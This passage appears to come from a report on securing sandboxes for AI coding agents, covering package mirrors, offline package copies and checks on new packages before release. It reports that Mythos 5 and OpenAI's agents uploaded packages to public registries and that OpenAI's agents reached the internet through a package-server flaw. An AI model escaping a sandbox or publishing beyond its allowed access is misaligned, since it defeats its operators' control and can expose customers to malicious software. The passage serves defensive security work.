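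The mirror needs the same care, because an agent could use it to get out of the sandbox. The agent should be able to download packages through it but not publish them, given that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents both uploaded packages to public registries. The company also has to keep the mirror's software up to date and watch its traffic, since a flaw in a package server let OpenAI's agents reach the internet. If a project uses only a known set of packages, the company can copy them into the sandbox beforehand and remove the connection altogether, as the NCSC prefers for high-risk work. A person or a separate job then has to fetch any other package the agent needs.

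Even a perfect sandbox protects only the place where the agent works. Suppose the tests pass and the agent proposes a change that records the malicious version in the project's lock file. If a colleague approves the change, the build server, which may hold a publishing token, will install the same version, and the finished program may include it when it ships to customers. The company therefore has to run its release jobs under similar restrictions and check each new package separately before it leaves the sandbox. That check depends on cooldowns, scanners and human reviewers, each of which misses some malicious packages.
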